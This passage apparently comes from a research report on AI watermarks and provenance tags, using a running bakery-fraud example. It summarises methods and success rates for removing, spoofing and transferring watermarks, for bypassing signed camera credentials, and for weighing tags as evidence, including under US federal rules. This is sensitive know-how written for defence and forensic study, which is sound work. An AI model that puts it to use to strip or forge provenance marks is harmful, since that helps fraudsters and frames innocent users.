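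Some watermarks change a picture's structure instead of its fine detail, which makes them harder to remove by regeneration. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2024) describes an attack that also works on these, without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the attack succeeded more than half the time, including on Google's SynthID.

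The most resistant structural watermark was still detectable in 43% of pictures after the attack. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that this makes such watermarks useless, but they can still help with tracing because many fraudsters produce more than one picture. If each of ten pictures had an independent 43% chance of keeping its watermark, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one kept it. The investigator would need a strict detection threshold, though, because checking ten pictures also creates ten chances of a false alarm.

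No attack works equally well on every watermark. On another watermark in its tests, SPFM-Net flipped only 12% of the bits, while UnMarker flipped 37%.

A public competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, "Erasing the Invisible", produced even higher removal rates. It had 65 participants, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025). The organisers provided 300 marked pictures in each of two tracks. Participants knew the watermarking methods in one track but not the other. The organisers set the detector to flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000, and also scored entries on how well they preserved picture quality.

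Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that the detector still found the watermark in 3.7% of their pictures when they knew the watermarking methods and in 4.3% when they didn't. Keeping a method secret therefore seems to offer little protection, though the challenge's two tracks may not have been equally difficult. The fifth-place team removed the watermark from all 150 of its test pictures. The two known methods were variants of published academic ones, so these rates may not apply to a commercial watermark such as SynthID.

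Participants could also submit entries and see their scores up to five times a day, an advantage a fraudster may lack. Young and colleagues warn that a public detector can provide similar feedback, and they recommend that companies add safeguards, such as using several watermarks, before opening one. Google's public SynthID detector lets the donor check the bakery photograph, but it may also let the fraudster check whether an altered copy still has the mark.

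People can also remove a watermark without meaning to. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that general-purpose editing models often removed watermarks better than specialised programs did, so a user who asks a general model to brighten a photograph may erase its watermark. One specialised program, UnMarker, did better when it could also crop the picture. The detector then found 18% of the watermarks, compared with 56% after editing by a general model. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends treating editing by general-purpose models as a stress test for any watermark, and telling users about the failures.

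If the editing service marks its own output, the edited picture loses the old tag but gets a new one. The new tag leads to the company that edited the picture, which may well have a record of the person who uploaded it.

### Rewritten text

A text watermark weakens as the words change. With the green-list method, replacing one word also changes the green list for the word after it, even if the next word stays the same.

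The fundraising appeal had 200 tokens, of which 90 were green, 40 more than chance would produce. Suppose somebody rewrites it so that only half of the tokens are unchanged and still follow the same token as before. The expected excess falls to 20, and z falls from 6.5 to about 3.3, below the threshold of 4. A text four times as long, rewritten to the same extent, would still have a z of about 6.5.

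Each replaced word disturbs up to four positions if the green list depends on the previous three tokens, compared with two if it depends on one. A test on one open model by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, is consistent with this. The best general rewriting method removed the watermark and kept acceptable quality in 59% to 63% of texts when the list depended on one token, and in 80% when it depended on three.

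The main experiment covered 26,096 outputs, six watermarks and five general removal methods, with detectors set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts. A separate language model scored the quality of each altered text, because removing a watermark doesn't help an attacker if it turns a phishing email into nonsense.

Ordinary rewriting by a language model worked best for removing watermarks while keeping the text's quality acceptable. For two of the three models tested, the detector found SynthID-Text's watermark in 192 of 200 news-style passages before rewriting. Rewriting removed it from 178 of these, and 170 of the rewritten passages also met the quality standard. A more targeted method removed the watermark from 186 of 191 passages, but only 49 of those met the standard.

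Attackers gained little by first trying to learn the watermark's hidden rules. The best method of this kind worked better than general rewriting in two of four settings and slightly worse in the other two.

The results probably overstate how often a person would accept the rewritten text, because no human readers judged it. Li and colleagues also tested an open implementation of SynthID-Text with a simple detector, and the detectors that Google and Anthropic use may do better. But tracing generally needs a much stricter threshold than 1%, which makes removal easier.

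A payload usually fails before the presence mark does, so light editing may leave enough evidence to name the provider but not the account.

### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better engineering cannot solve this problem completely. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously reducing the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

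1. The attacker can judge whether an altered text or picture is still as good a response to the original prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Enough of these changes, made one after another, can lead from any good response to any other.

The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. After enough steps, the result depends almost entirely on how the attacker makes changes rather than on the starting text. Mathematicians call this *mixing*, by analogy with shuffling cards until their original order no longer matters.

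The proof then uses the detector's low rate of false alarms. If a detector flags only 1% of texts unrelated to its key, it will flag the attacker's final text only about 1% of the time, because that text is no longer related to the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method. A provider could prevent this only by accepting more false alarms, which would make the watermark useless as evidence.

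The simplest version of the theorem guarantees less than this. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time, because the proof requires good responses to be connected only above a median level of quality. If they are also connected at lower levels, the success rate approaches 90%.

The attacker is free to change the text's meaning. The bakery fraudster needs an appeal that brings in money, and a different story about the fire might work just as well. Someone who wants to spread a particular false statement has less freedom to change it.

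The assumptions fail when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because better models should also be better at judging quality.

In a test of the idea on 200-token news passages, the average green-list z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, at −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

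Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They altered texts in up to 1,000 steps and asked language models which of two originals each one came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts could still be matched to their originals. The best automatic judge of quality had an accuracy score of only about 77%.

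Attacks of this kind removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average. Human readers then compared a sample of these texts with the originals and found that most were worse. Adjusting for this loss of quality reduced the success rate to about 10%.

These results show that the random walk is a slow and unreliable attack, but they don't show that watermarks are safe. Complete mixing is enough to remove a watermark but isn't necessary. The 26% success rate shows that a story can lose the word choices that carry the mark long before it becomes a different story. Li and colleagues' much higher rates suggest that rewriting a whole passage with a capable model works better than making many small changes, although part of the difference may come from their automatic quality check.

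The failure to mix could help investigators, because if an altered text still resembles its original, a provider that kept the original response might recognise it without a watermark. But Harel-Canada and colleagues' models only had to choose between two candidates, and a provider would have to search millions of records.

The theorem also does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues call *weak* watermarks, which resist only specified changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. These can still make misuse harder and can be used to trace the exact text or picture that a model produced. They work against a person who pastes a chatbot's answer into an email, but not against a determined attacker.

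### Watermarks in openly released models

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may not need to remove a watermark, because they can leave out any mark added by software separate from the model. The green-list method, SynthID-Text and the default watermark for the Stable Diffusion image models all rely on such software.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) identifies locally run tools as a gap in systems that rely on AI companies' cooperation. A law requiring a company to mark its service's output can't ensure that every private copy of an open model also marks its output.

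Building the watermark into the model's weights closes part of this gap. Stable Signature does this for images, and PRO does it for open language models.

Phan and colleagues report that, like further training, merging the marked model with another model can weaken such a mark. So can distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the marked model's output. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with full access to the model, and users of open models have that access.

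Even an intact mark in the weights may not be enough to trace one harmful message. According to Phan and colleagues, verification may require combining evidence from many outputs. A company that suspects a competitor of copying its model can collect many outputs, but the victim of a single phishing email has only one text. Other methods, such as EmMark, put a signature in the weights that can show where a seized copy of a model came from, but it can't help an investigator who has only the text.

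### Whose tags survive

Tags are most likely to survive on the output of people who don't think about them. Suppose 900 careless people and 100 careful people each make one fake fundraising picture, and tags survive on half of the careless group's pictures but only 2% of the careful group's. Investigators would find tags on 450 pictures from the careless group and two from the careful group. The careful group made 10% of all the pictures but only 0.4% of those that still have tags.

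Studying only traced cases would make almost all offenders look careless. It could also make the companies that tag their output most thoroughly look like the source of most harmful pictures, because pictures from other sources would be missing from the count.

Removing tags doesn't have to take skill. Storm-2139's customers typed prompts into a program that could remove the Content Credentials for them. Once somebody builds removal into a popular tool, even careless users' pictures will lose their tags.

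*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating a missing tag as suspicious would work only if genuine content also had tags and platforms preserved them. Otherwise, most untagged pictures would be ordinary photographs, and suspicion would fall on people whose camera never added a tag or whose social platform removed it.

A company's detector can miss its own output. According to the EBU, an association of European broadcasters, TikTok warns that content made with its tools may have only weak signals because the metadata is gone, the watermark has degraded, or the content is older than the tagging system.

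## How tags are spoofed

A detector can also find a company's tag in something the company's model did not produce. Often this requires no forgery. Whoever made the Melissa file started from a copy of the Shiver document, and Word kept the old document's GUID. Watermarked text has the same problem, because an edited copy keeps most of the original's watermark even if the edit reverses the text's meaning.

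### Small edits to marked text

Suppose a baker whose shop burned down uses a chatbot to write an honest appeal for money. The appeal has 200 tokens, of which 90 are green. A fraudster copies it and changes the baker's name, address and bank details, which replaces ten green tokens with red ones. The detector now counts 80 green tokens, and z is (80 − 50)/6.1, or about 4.9.

This ignores the effect on the following tokens, which would remove about two more green tokens on average and lower z to about 4.6, still above the threshold of 4. The test would correctly show that a model wrote most of the appeal, but a donor cares most about the bank details, which the model did not write.

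A payload would probably survive the fraudster's edits as well. WeaveMark recovered most 16-bit payloads after 10% of the tokens had been replaced with synonyms, twice the share that the fraudster replaced. If the payload identified the baker's account, anyone who decoded it would trace the fraudulent appeal to the baker.

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, measured how much an attacker can change in this way. In one example, they edited a short watermarked biography of Alan Turing to say that he was born in 1950 instead of 1912, was American instead of British, and contributed to musicology. The text's z-score was 5.98 both before and after the edits.

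The researchers then had GPT-4 make small changes to watermarked texts so that they became false. After the changes, 94% of the texts still scored above the detection threshold of 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 92 were fluent and contained inaccurate or opposite statements. They also tried inserting offensive words at random positions. The typical 200-token text could contain about 40 such words before the detector stopped finding the watermark. Randomly placed offensive words would look odd to a reader, so the GPT-4 test is closer to what a careful forger would do.

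### Imitating a watermark from many outputs

A forger who only makes small edits is limited to texts that resemble an existing one. To put a company's watermark on a text of their own choosing, a forger without the key has to learn which words the watermark makes more likely. They can learn this from thousands of answers from the company's model, where those words appear more often than usual.

In *DITTO* (2025), An, Park and colleagues trained a small open model on about 10,000 watermarked texts from another model. The small model learned the watermark's bias toward certain words along with everything else in the texts. The researchers compared its word choices before and after training and averaged the differences over many contexts. Averaging largely cancelled out what the model had learned about particular subjects and left an estimate of the watermark that they could apply to new text.

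The results varied with the type of writing. With a green-list watermark, 51% of the forged book reports passed a threshold that only one unmarked text in 1,000 should pass, compared with 65% of genuinely marked reports. For forged creative writing, the paper gives 85% in one table and 64% in another, apparently for the same test. When the researchers imitated SynthID-Text, 80% of the forged creative writing passed, but only 8% of the forged book reports did. An and colleagues conclude that their method can imitate watermarks universally, but the book report results don't support this.

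A stricter threshold would stop some of these forgeries. In the green-list test, about one unmarked text in 1,250 would score as high as the typical forged book report, so that report would fail the threshold of one in 30,000. The typical piece of creative writing with an imitated SynthID-Text mark would pass that threshold easily.

Forgers need many samples of watermarked text. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which at most 9% of attempts to produce harmful text with a forged mark succeeded when the forger had 100 samples or fewer. With 10,000 samples, between 63% and 79% succeeded. An ordinary customer could collect 10,000 answers from a chatbot.

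A public detector that returns an exact score could make forgery easier, because a forger could try different wordings and see which ones raise the score. Pang and colleagues suggest adding a small random error to the score. The error should stay the same for a given text, because a forger could otherwise remove it by submitting the text repeatedly and averaging the scores.

Imitation is a poor way to frame another customer. If each account had its own payload, all the answers a forger collected from their own account would contain that account's number, and a model trained on them would presumably reproduce it, identifying the forger. To frame somebody else, the forger would need thousands of answers from that person's account.

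### Moving a watermark to another picture

A forger needs only one marked picture to copy some watermarks that are hidden in an image model's starting noise. The forger can recover the noise by running a similar model in reverse, which requires no key. The forger can then generate a completely different picture from that noise, or slightly alter a real photograph so that it appears to have come from the same noise.

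*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks on two watermarks for Stable Diffusion. The detector accepted 92% to 97% of the newly generated forgeries when the forger used the same model as the watermark's owner, and 69% to 87% when the forger used an older version. It accepted at least 98% of the altered photographs in both cases.

Both watermarks look like random noise to anyone without the key, but this didn't prevent forgery, because a forger can copy the noise without finding the pattern in it. However, the experiments tested research watermarks and don't show that SynthID or Microsoft's watermark would be as easy to transfer.

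Forged marks can discredit real photographs used as evidence. If the bakery fire had been real and the landlord's fault, the landlord could have put an AI company's watermark on the photograph and claimed the photograph was fake.

A watermark also keeps its payload when someone moves it to another picture. A stranger could therefore take the watermark from a picture that a user posted publicly and put that user's account number on a different picture.

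### False content under a valid signature

Forging a digital signature is much harder than imitating a watermark, but a forger may be able to get a genuine signature on false content. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. In early September, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could bypass the authenticity check, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

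Horshack first got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. Within weeks, he had a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes what followed.

The signature correctly showed that a Nikon camera had signed the file, and nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography to produce it. But people would naturally and wrongly conclude that the camera had also photographed the scene. Any system that signs files automatically also depends on controlling what reaches the signer.

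Nikon suspended the service and decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports. It told customers that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was probably the only safe choice, since a signature on a genuine photograph looked the same as one on a forgery. But photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their proof.

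Revocation works only if the software that verifies signatures checks for it. In September 2025, the available tools did not do so by default, so Horshack's pictures still passed until he switched the check on. Even after the suspension, a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. An investigator who relies on a valid signature should find out whether the software checked for revocation.

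### Choosing among several keys at random

Aremu and colleagues propose a way to defend existing watermarks against imitation. The provider keeps several secret keys and picks one at random for each answer. The detector tests all of them and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. A forger who trains a model on thousands of answers captures a mixture of the patterns from all the keys, so the forged text tends to match several keys at once.

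Suppose there are r keys, and a forged text matches each of them independently with probability p. The probability that exactly one matches is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1)

With four keys, the chance that forged text matches exactly one is at most about 42%, which occurs when the text has a one-in-four chance of matching each key. A better imitation is less likely to match only one. If the forged text matches each key 90% of the time, it matches exactly one only about 0.4% of the time.

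In the experiments, using four keys reduced the success rate of one kind of imitation from 64–87% to 15–26%. For a method that, like DITTO, trains a model on the marked answers, the rate fell from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another. The detector missed at most 3% of genuine texts.

The 42% limit no longer holds if the forger can sort the answers by key and train on only one group. With examples labelled by key, up to 65% of forgeries succeeded. Even without labels, the success rate reached 62% against a watermark with one fixed green list and 45% against one whose lists depended on the context. The defence is useful, but it depends on keys that are hard to tell apart.

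Pang and colleagues found that using more keys also makes a watermark easier to remove. Mistral already picks one of several sets of keys for each request to keep its answers varied. This would protect against imitation only if its detector also rejected text that matched more than one set.

An honest user's text can also match two keys, for example if the user joins paragraphs from two answers. Aremu and colleagues recommend flagging such text for review rather than treating it as proof of forgery.

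Random keys don't protect the baker, because the fraudster copied a single genuine answer, which still matches exactly one key. For the same reason, random keys can't stop somebody from moving a watermark from a single picture to another.

### Watermarks that reveal a forgery attempt

*Reject and Report* offers a defence for images. Each value in the starting noise has a sign, plus or minus, and a size. The two watermarks that Wang and colleagues tested use only the signs. Their method, Tripwire-WM, hides a 128-bit summary of the picture's content in the sizes. A forger who copies the noise also copies the summary, so the detector compares the summary with what the picture shows and reports a forgery if they don't match.

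The summary has to describe a picture that doesn't exist yet, so the system generates a draft, summarises it and then generates the final picture. This takes 6 seconds instead of 3.

The table gives the results when the forger used the owner's own image model.

| Picture | Accepted as genuine | Reported as forged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine marked picture | 99.0–99.6% | 0.3–1.0% |
| New picture from copied noise, ordinary photo captions | 1.4–1.8% | 93.9–94.3% |
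| New picture from copied noise, prompts written for Stable Diffusion | 11.3–13.4% | 78.3–81.9% |
| Real photograph altered to carry the mark | 0% | 100% |

Some of the remaining pictures no longer had a detectable watermark, and the rest had one whose summary the detector could not read. Keeping both groups separate from forgeries is sensible, because ordinary blurring or compression can damage the summary. After such changes, the detector reported at most 1% of genuine pictures as forged.

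Reporting a forgery is more useful to a provider than simply rejecting it. An earlier method, SemBind, also rejected many forgeries, but the provider could not tell them from pictures without a watermark, so it would not have known it was under attack. Tripwire-WM also gives each picture its own number, which the provider can use to find the picture that the forger copied.

But the summary is coarse, so it can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. A forger might well succeed in moving the watermark from a picture of one burnt-out bakery to a picture of another, and a change to the sign over the door in a watermarked picture would probably go unnoticed.

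The method also relies on the secrecy of the program that writes the summaries. When the forger had that program in a test, the detector accepted up to 83% of the forgeries. An additional check stopped all of them, but Wang and colleagues warn that a forger could adapt to it. They also assume that forgers can't query the detector, and say that a public detector would have to limit queries. Limiting queries would be difficult for companies that follow the EU code, which promises several groups unlimited access to detection tools.

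### Watermarks tied to meaning

Text watermarks can also depend on content. In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), Li An, Yujian Liu and colleagues derive the green list from the meaning of the whole text instead of the preceding words. They trained a model to produce nearly the same list for a paraphrase but a very different one when someone reverses the text's sentiment or adds hate speech. After such a change, most of the old green words are no longer green, and the watermark disappears.

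The table compares this method with the ordinary green-list method on news-style texts from an open model. The figures give the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A good result is high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

| Method | Unedited | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
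| Green list from preceding words | 100% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| Green list from meaning | 98% | 72% | 35% | 34% |

The new method clearly works against the two kinds of attack it was trained on. But the fraudster who replaces the baker's bank details doesn't reverse the appeal's sentiment or add hate speech, so the green list and the watermark would probably stay much the same. The false biography of Turing might pass the watermark check for the same reason.

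The method also has to start from a finished text, which the model then rewrites with the watermark, so a chatbot would in effect have to write every answer twice.

When a forged text loses its watermark, the provider doesn't learn of the attempt. *DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this with two watermark patterns. The patterns match for harmless text and differ for malicious text, and the software uses the second one whenever the model itself starts to write something malicious. If a malicious passage lacks the second pattern, an attacker probably added the passage later, so a provider could distinguish it from harmful text that its model wrote.

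On average, DualGuard ranked an altered text above an unaltered one 93% of the time, but it is less useful for tracing than that figure suggests. With false alarms on 5% of unaltered texts, DualGuard caught between 26% and 78% of the altered ones, depending on the model and the kind of text. A provider that checked thousands of texts could not accuse anybody on that basis. The fraudster's new bank details would again be hard to catch, because they are not malicious language.

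### Surviving edits and vouching for every word

These defences all conflict with the need for a watermark to survive editing, so that a phishing email still has its mark after somebody corrects a few words. Pang and colleagues define a robust watermark as one that very probably survives any edit up to a certain size. Such edits include inserting the word "not", so a watermark can't survive all small edits and also disappear whenever one changes the meaning.

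A provider could avoid the problem by signing the exact text. If the baker's chatbot had signed the appeal, changing one digit of the account number would have invalidated the signature. But correcting a spelling mistake would have done the same, and the fraudster could have copied the text without the signature.

A watermark is evidence that much of a text came from a provider's model, while a valid signature shows that the provider signed exactly these words. Pang and colleagues recommend combining them. If the watermark is present but the signature fails, somebody has changed the text since the model wrote it. This check works for pasted text only if the signature is in the words themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a method, Bileve, that puts it there and labels such altered text as tampered with, although the method changes the model's choice of words.

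A failed signature doesn't show whether someone corrected a comma or changed the account number. If the provider still had the baker's original appeal in its logs, it could compare the two versions and see which tokens the fraudster had replaced.

### Framing a provider or an account

A forger who frames a provider can damage its reputation and perhaps expose it to legal claims. The provider at least has the keys, the detector and its own logs. If it finds the original answer, it can show which words somebody added. A missing record is weaker evidence of forgery, because the log may have expired after 30 days or the customer may have had a zero-retention contract. Outsiders would also have to trust a search by a company with a good reason to deny responsibility.

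A framed customer like the baker is worse off because they can't run the provider's detector or search its logs. They may learn of the problem only when the provider suspends the account or the police call. They may have kept the original conversation, but that helps only if an investigator asks for it before drawing a conclusion.

The forger needs only something that the baker has published, not access to the baker's account. Spoofing therefore differs from stealing a password or an API key. Changing the password would not help, and the provider's login records would contain nothing unusual.

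This is a reason to give each output its own number instead of embedding an account number, which leads directly to a person. With an output's number, the provider first finds one particular text or picture, which it can compare with the artifact under investigation. If the number belongs to a birthday card and the artifact is a picture of a burnt-out bakery, somebody has moved the watermark. The provider would need to keep only a perceptual hash of the birthday card to detect the difference.

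The comparison can clear the account holder of generating the harmful picture, but not of forging its watermark, since people can copy watermarks from their own pictures. An investigator would then have to find out who else had seen the birthday card. Almost anyone could have used the card if it had been on a public website for a year, but the list of suspects would be much shorter if the account holder had never shared it.

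## How much a matching tag proves

Suppose an investigator finds a 64-bit payload in the bakery picture, and it matches the greeting-card app's number. The app may have made the picture, but somebody may also have copied the watermark from one of the app's birthday cards, or the payload may match by chance. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the match is if the app made the picture than if it did not.

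### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of finding the tag if the named deployment made the artifact, divided by the probability of finding it if the deployment did not. A ratio of 1 means that the tag is no help. Three quantities determine the ratio:

- s is the chance that an artifact from this deployment has lost its tag.
- f is the chance that an artifact from elsewhere matches this deployment by accident.
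- q is the chance that an artifact from elsewhere carries a spoofed tag naming this deployment.

An artifact from the deployment still has its tag with probability 1 − s. Since f and q are both small, an artifact from elsewhere has a matching tag with a probability of about f + q. Therefore

likelihood ratio = (1 − s) / (f + q)

Suppose s is 0.3, q is 0.001, and f is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of an accidental match when a provider tolerates eight wrong bits out of 64. The ratio is then about 700, and spoofing determines it almost entirely. If nobody spoofed tags, the ratio would be 2.5 billion, but a longer payload that reduced f to zero would leave it at about 700.

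The investigator needs a starting estimate, called a prior, to turn the ratio into a probability. If 10,000 deployments could have made the picture and all are equally likely, the odds that the greeting-card app made it are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 700 gives odds of 700 to 9,999, or a probability of about 6.5%.

Suppose there are ten million pictures, 1,000 from each of 10,000 deployments. Of the app's own 1,000 pictures, 700 still have their tag. Of the other 9,999,000, one in 1,000, or 9,999, has a spoofed tag naming the app. So only 700 of the 10,699 pictures with the app's tag came from the app.

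Lawyers would call it the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude that the app is 99.9% likely to be the source because only one picture in 1,000 from elsewhere has a spoofed tag. The risk of laboratory error similarly limits what a forensic DNA match can prove. Two people's full profiles may match by coincidence only once in a billion comparisons, but laboratories mix up or misread samples far more often.

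The value of q is the weakest part of the calculation. Laboratory tests measure how often forgery attempts succeed, not how often people make them. A q of 0.001 can't be right for all 10,000 deployments, because the average picture would then carry about ten spoofed tags. It could be right for a deployment that forgers target, perhaps because it has published thousands of pictures they can copy from. If 1% of all pictures had a spoofed tag and forgers chose deployments at random, q would be one in a million.

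The table varies q and holds s, f and the prior fixed. The last column adds a match in the deployment's log as a second piece of evidence, with an assumed likelihood ratio of 1,000.

| Chance of a spoof naming this deployment (q) | Likelihood ratio of the tag | Probability after the tag | Probability after the tag and the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 98.6% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 41% | 99.9% |
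| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 6.5% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 0.7% | 87.5% |

A probability of 6.5% justifies searching the app's log but not suspending its account. The same tag would prove much more if the investigator already had other evidence against the app. If that evidence had made the app 50% likely to be the source, a ratio of 700 would raise the probability to 99.9%.

A mistake in reading the tag has the same effect as a spoof, so its probability also belongs in the denominator. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's chatbot Gemini seemed to repeat the SynthID result for the first file in a chat when users asked about later files. Anyone who checked a marked picture and then a genuine photograph would have got a false positive for the photograph. Google told the site on 16 July that it had resolved the issue. Repeating the check in a new session can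 guard against this kind of error, but not against spoofing.

The calculation also has to address the right claim. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID detection means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the item. This may be enough to expose a hoax. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell whose watermark survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms. Nobody needed to know which account had made the picture to show that it was fake. In the bakery case, even if investigators were certain about the account, they would still have to establish whether its holder committed the fraud or only illustrated a short story.

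### What a missing tag means

The greeting-card app's tag is missing with probability 0.3 if the app made the picture and 0.999 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.3, so a missing tag is weak evidence that the app didn't make the picture.

With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the missing tag lowers the probability that the app is the source to about 1 in 33,000, but nobody had a reason to suspect the app in the first place. If other evidence had made the app 50% likely to be the source, the missing tag would reduce this to 23%. That could be enough to make an investigator look at other suspects, but it wouldn't rule out the app.

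The ratio depends heavily on where the copy came from. When The Washington Post posted a marked video on eight social platforms, all of them removed its Content Credentials. For signed metadata in a file from such a platform, s and the ratio are therefore both close to 1, so missing metadata is almost no evidence either way. If an investigator had the original file from the platform and the app's watermark was missing from only 2% of such files, the ratio would be 0.02. A missing watermark would then be good evidence that the app didn't make the picture, unless somebody had removed the watermark before uploading it.

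A careful fraudster would have stripped the tag. For someone who strips tags from 98% of their pictures, a missing tag has a likelihood ratio of 0.98. A missing tag can therefore be fairly good evidence in a careless suspect's favor but almost none in a careful one's, and an investigator often doesn't know which the suspect is.

### When corroboration is independent

Multiplying the tag's ratio by the log's is correct only if the two are independent, meaning here that a false match on the tag doesn't make a false match in the log more likely.

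Looking up the tag's number in the provider's table doesn't meet this condition. The lookup would succeed even if somebody had copied the watermark from a birthday card, because the number would be genuine and the table would correctly link it to the greeting-card app. It therefore adds no evidence beyond the tag itself. A better test is to search the app's log for a picture that looks like the one under investigation. Ideally, whoever compares the pictures would not know which app the tag was linked to.

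Searching for similar content is less useful against someone who edits a genuine output. The fraudster who put new bank details into the honest baker's appeal would leave the watermark and most of the wording intact, so the tag and the log would both lead to the baker. In that case, a ratio of 1,000 for the log match would be far too high.

If a thief uses an app's stolen API key, the provider may write the app's number into the watermark and record the request under the app's account. Both records come from the same key, so both would wrongly suggest that the app's developer was responsible.

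Two marks from one system may also be little stronger as evidence than one. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could upload it to OpenAI's image tool and ask for a trivial change. The new file would probably have both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, and both would make the photograph look fabricated by AI.

An investigator who gave each mark a ratio of 700 and multiplied them would raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 98%. But if nine out of ten spoofed pictures with the first mark also have the second, finding the second mark would multiply the odds by at most about 1.1, raising the probability from 6.5% to only about 7%. Having both marks is more useful against a forger who can move a watermark to another picture but cannot get a valid signature.

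The best corroboration usually comes from an organisation that had no part in creating the tag, such as a telephone company, a bank or the platform where somebody posted the artifact. The connection records provided this corroboration in the Melissa case.

### Authentication in US federal courts

American federal courts distinguish whether evidence is authentic from whether it is reliable. For authenticity, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it says it is. An OpenAI employee could probably meet this standard for a log by explaining how the company creates and stores it.

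Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. The criticism is fair for watermarks, because a printout can be the genuine output of Anthropic's detector even if the detector was wrong.

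Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can authenticate an electronic system's output with a written certificate instead of testifying in person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, points out that such a certificate does not establish reliability.

If an expert testifies about the detector, Rule 702 applies. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if the donor in the bakery case runs the picture through Google's public detector and tells the court what appeared on the screen.

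The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. The public could comment until 16 February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, so the committee changed it to "artificial intelligence". The new draft would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

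Rule 707 is not in force and may never take effect. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The new draft also leaves unclear which tags it would cover. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A neural network that scores a picture for a watermark would probably qualify. A program that checks a C2PA signature probably wouldn't, because it only does fixed arithmetic. The green-list detector could be argued either way.

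### Error rates and secret detectors

The committee's draft note to Rule 707 lists questions worth asking about any watermark detector, even without the rule. A judge should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. A detector that works well on unedited 400-token essays may do much worse on a paraphrased 60-token message. The judge should also consider which records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Reproducing the output for an old email could depend on whether the provider still has the key from that year.

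Research papers often don't measure how often a decoder assigns an innocent user's number to somebody else's text, which is the error that matters most to a defendant. Xu and colleagues designed a payload watermark for tracing misuse, and their stated objective is to recover the correct message as often as possible while preserving the text's quality. That objective sets no limit on how often an innocent user may be wrongly identified.

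Even a careful validation study would measure only f and s, because q depends on how people behave outside the laboratory. In the example, a spoofed match would be about 3.6 million times as likely as a coincidental one, so an expert who told a jury that the chance of a false match was 2.8 in ten billion would be correct only about coincidental matches.

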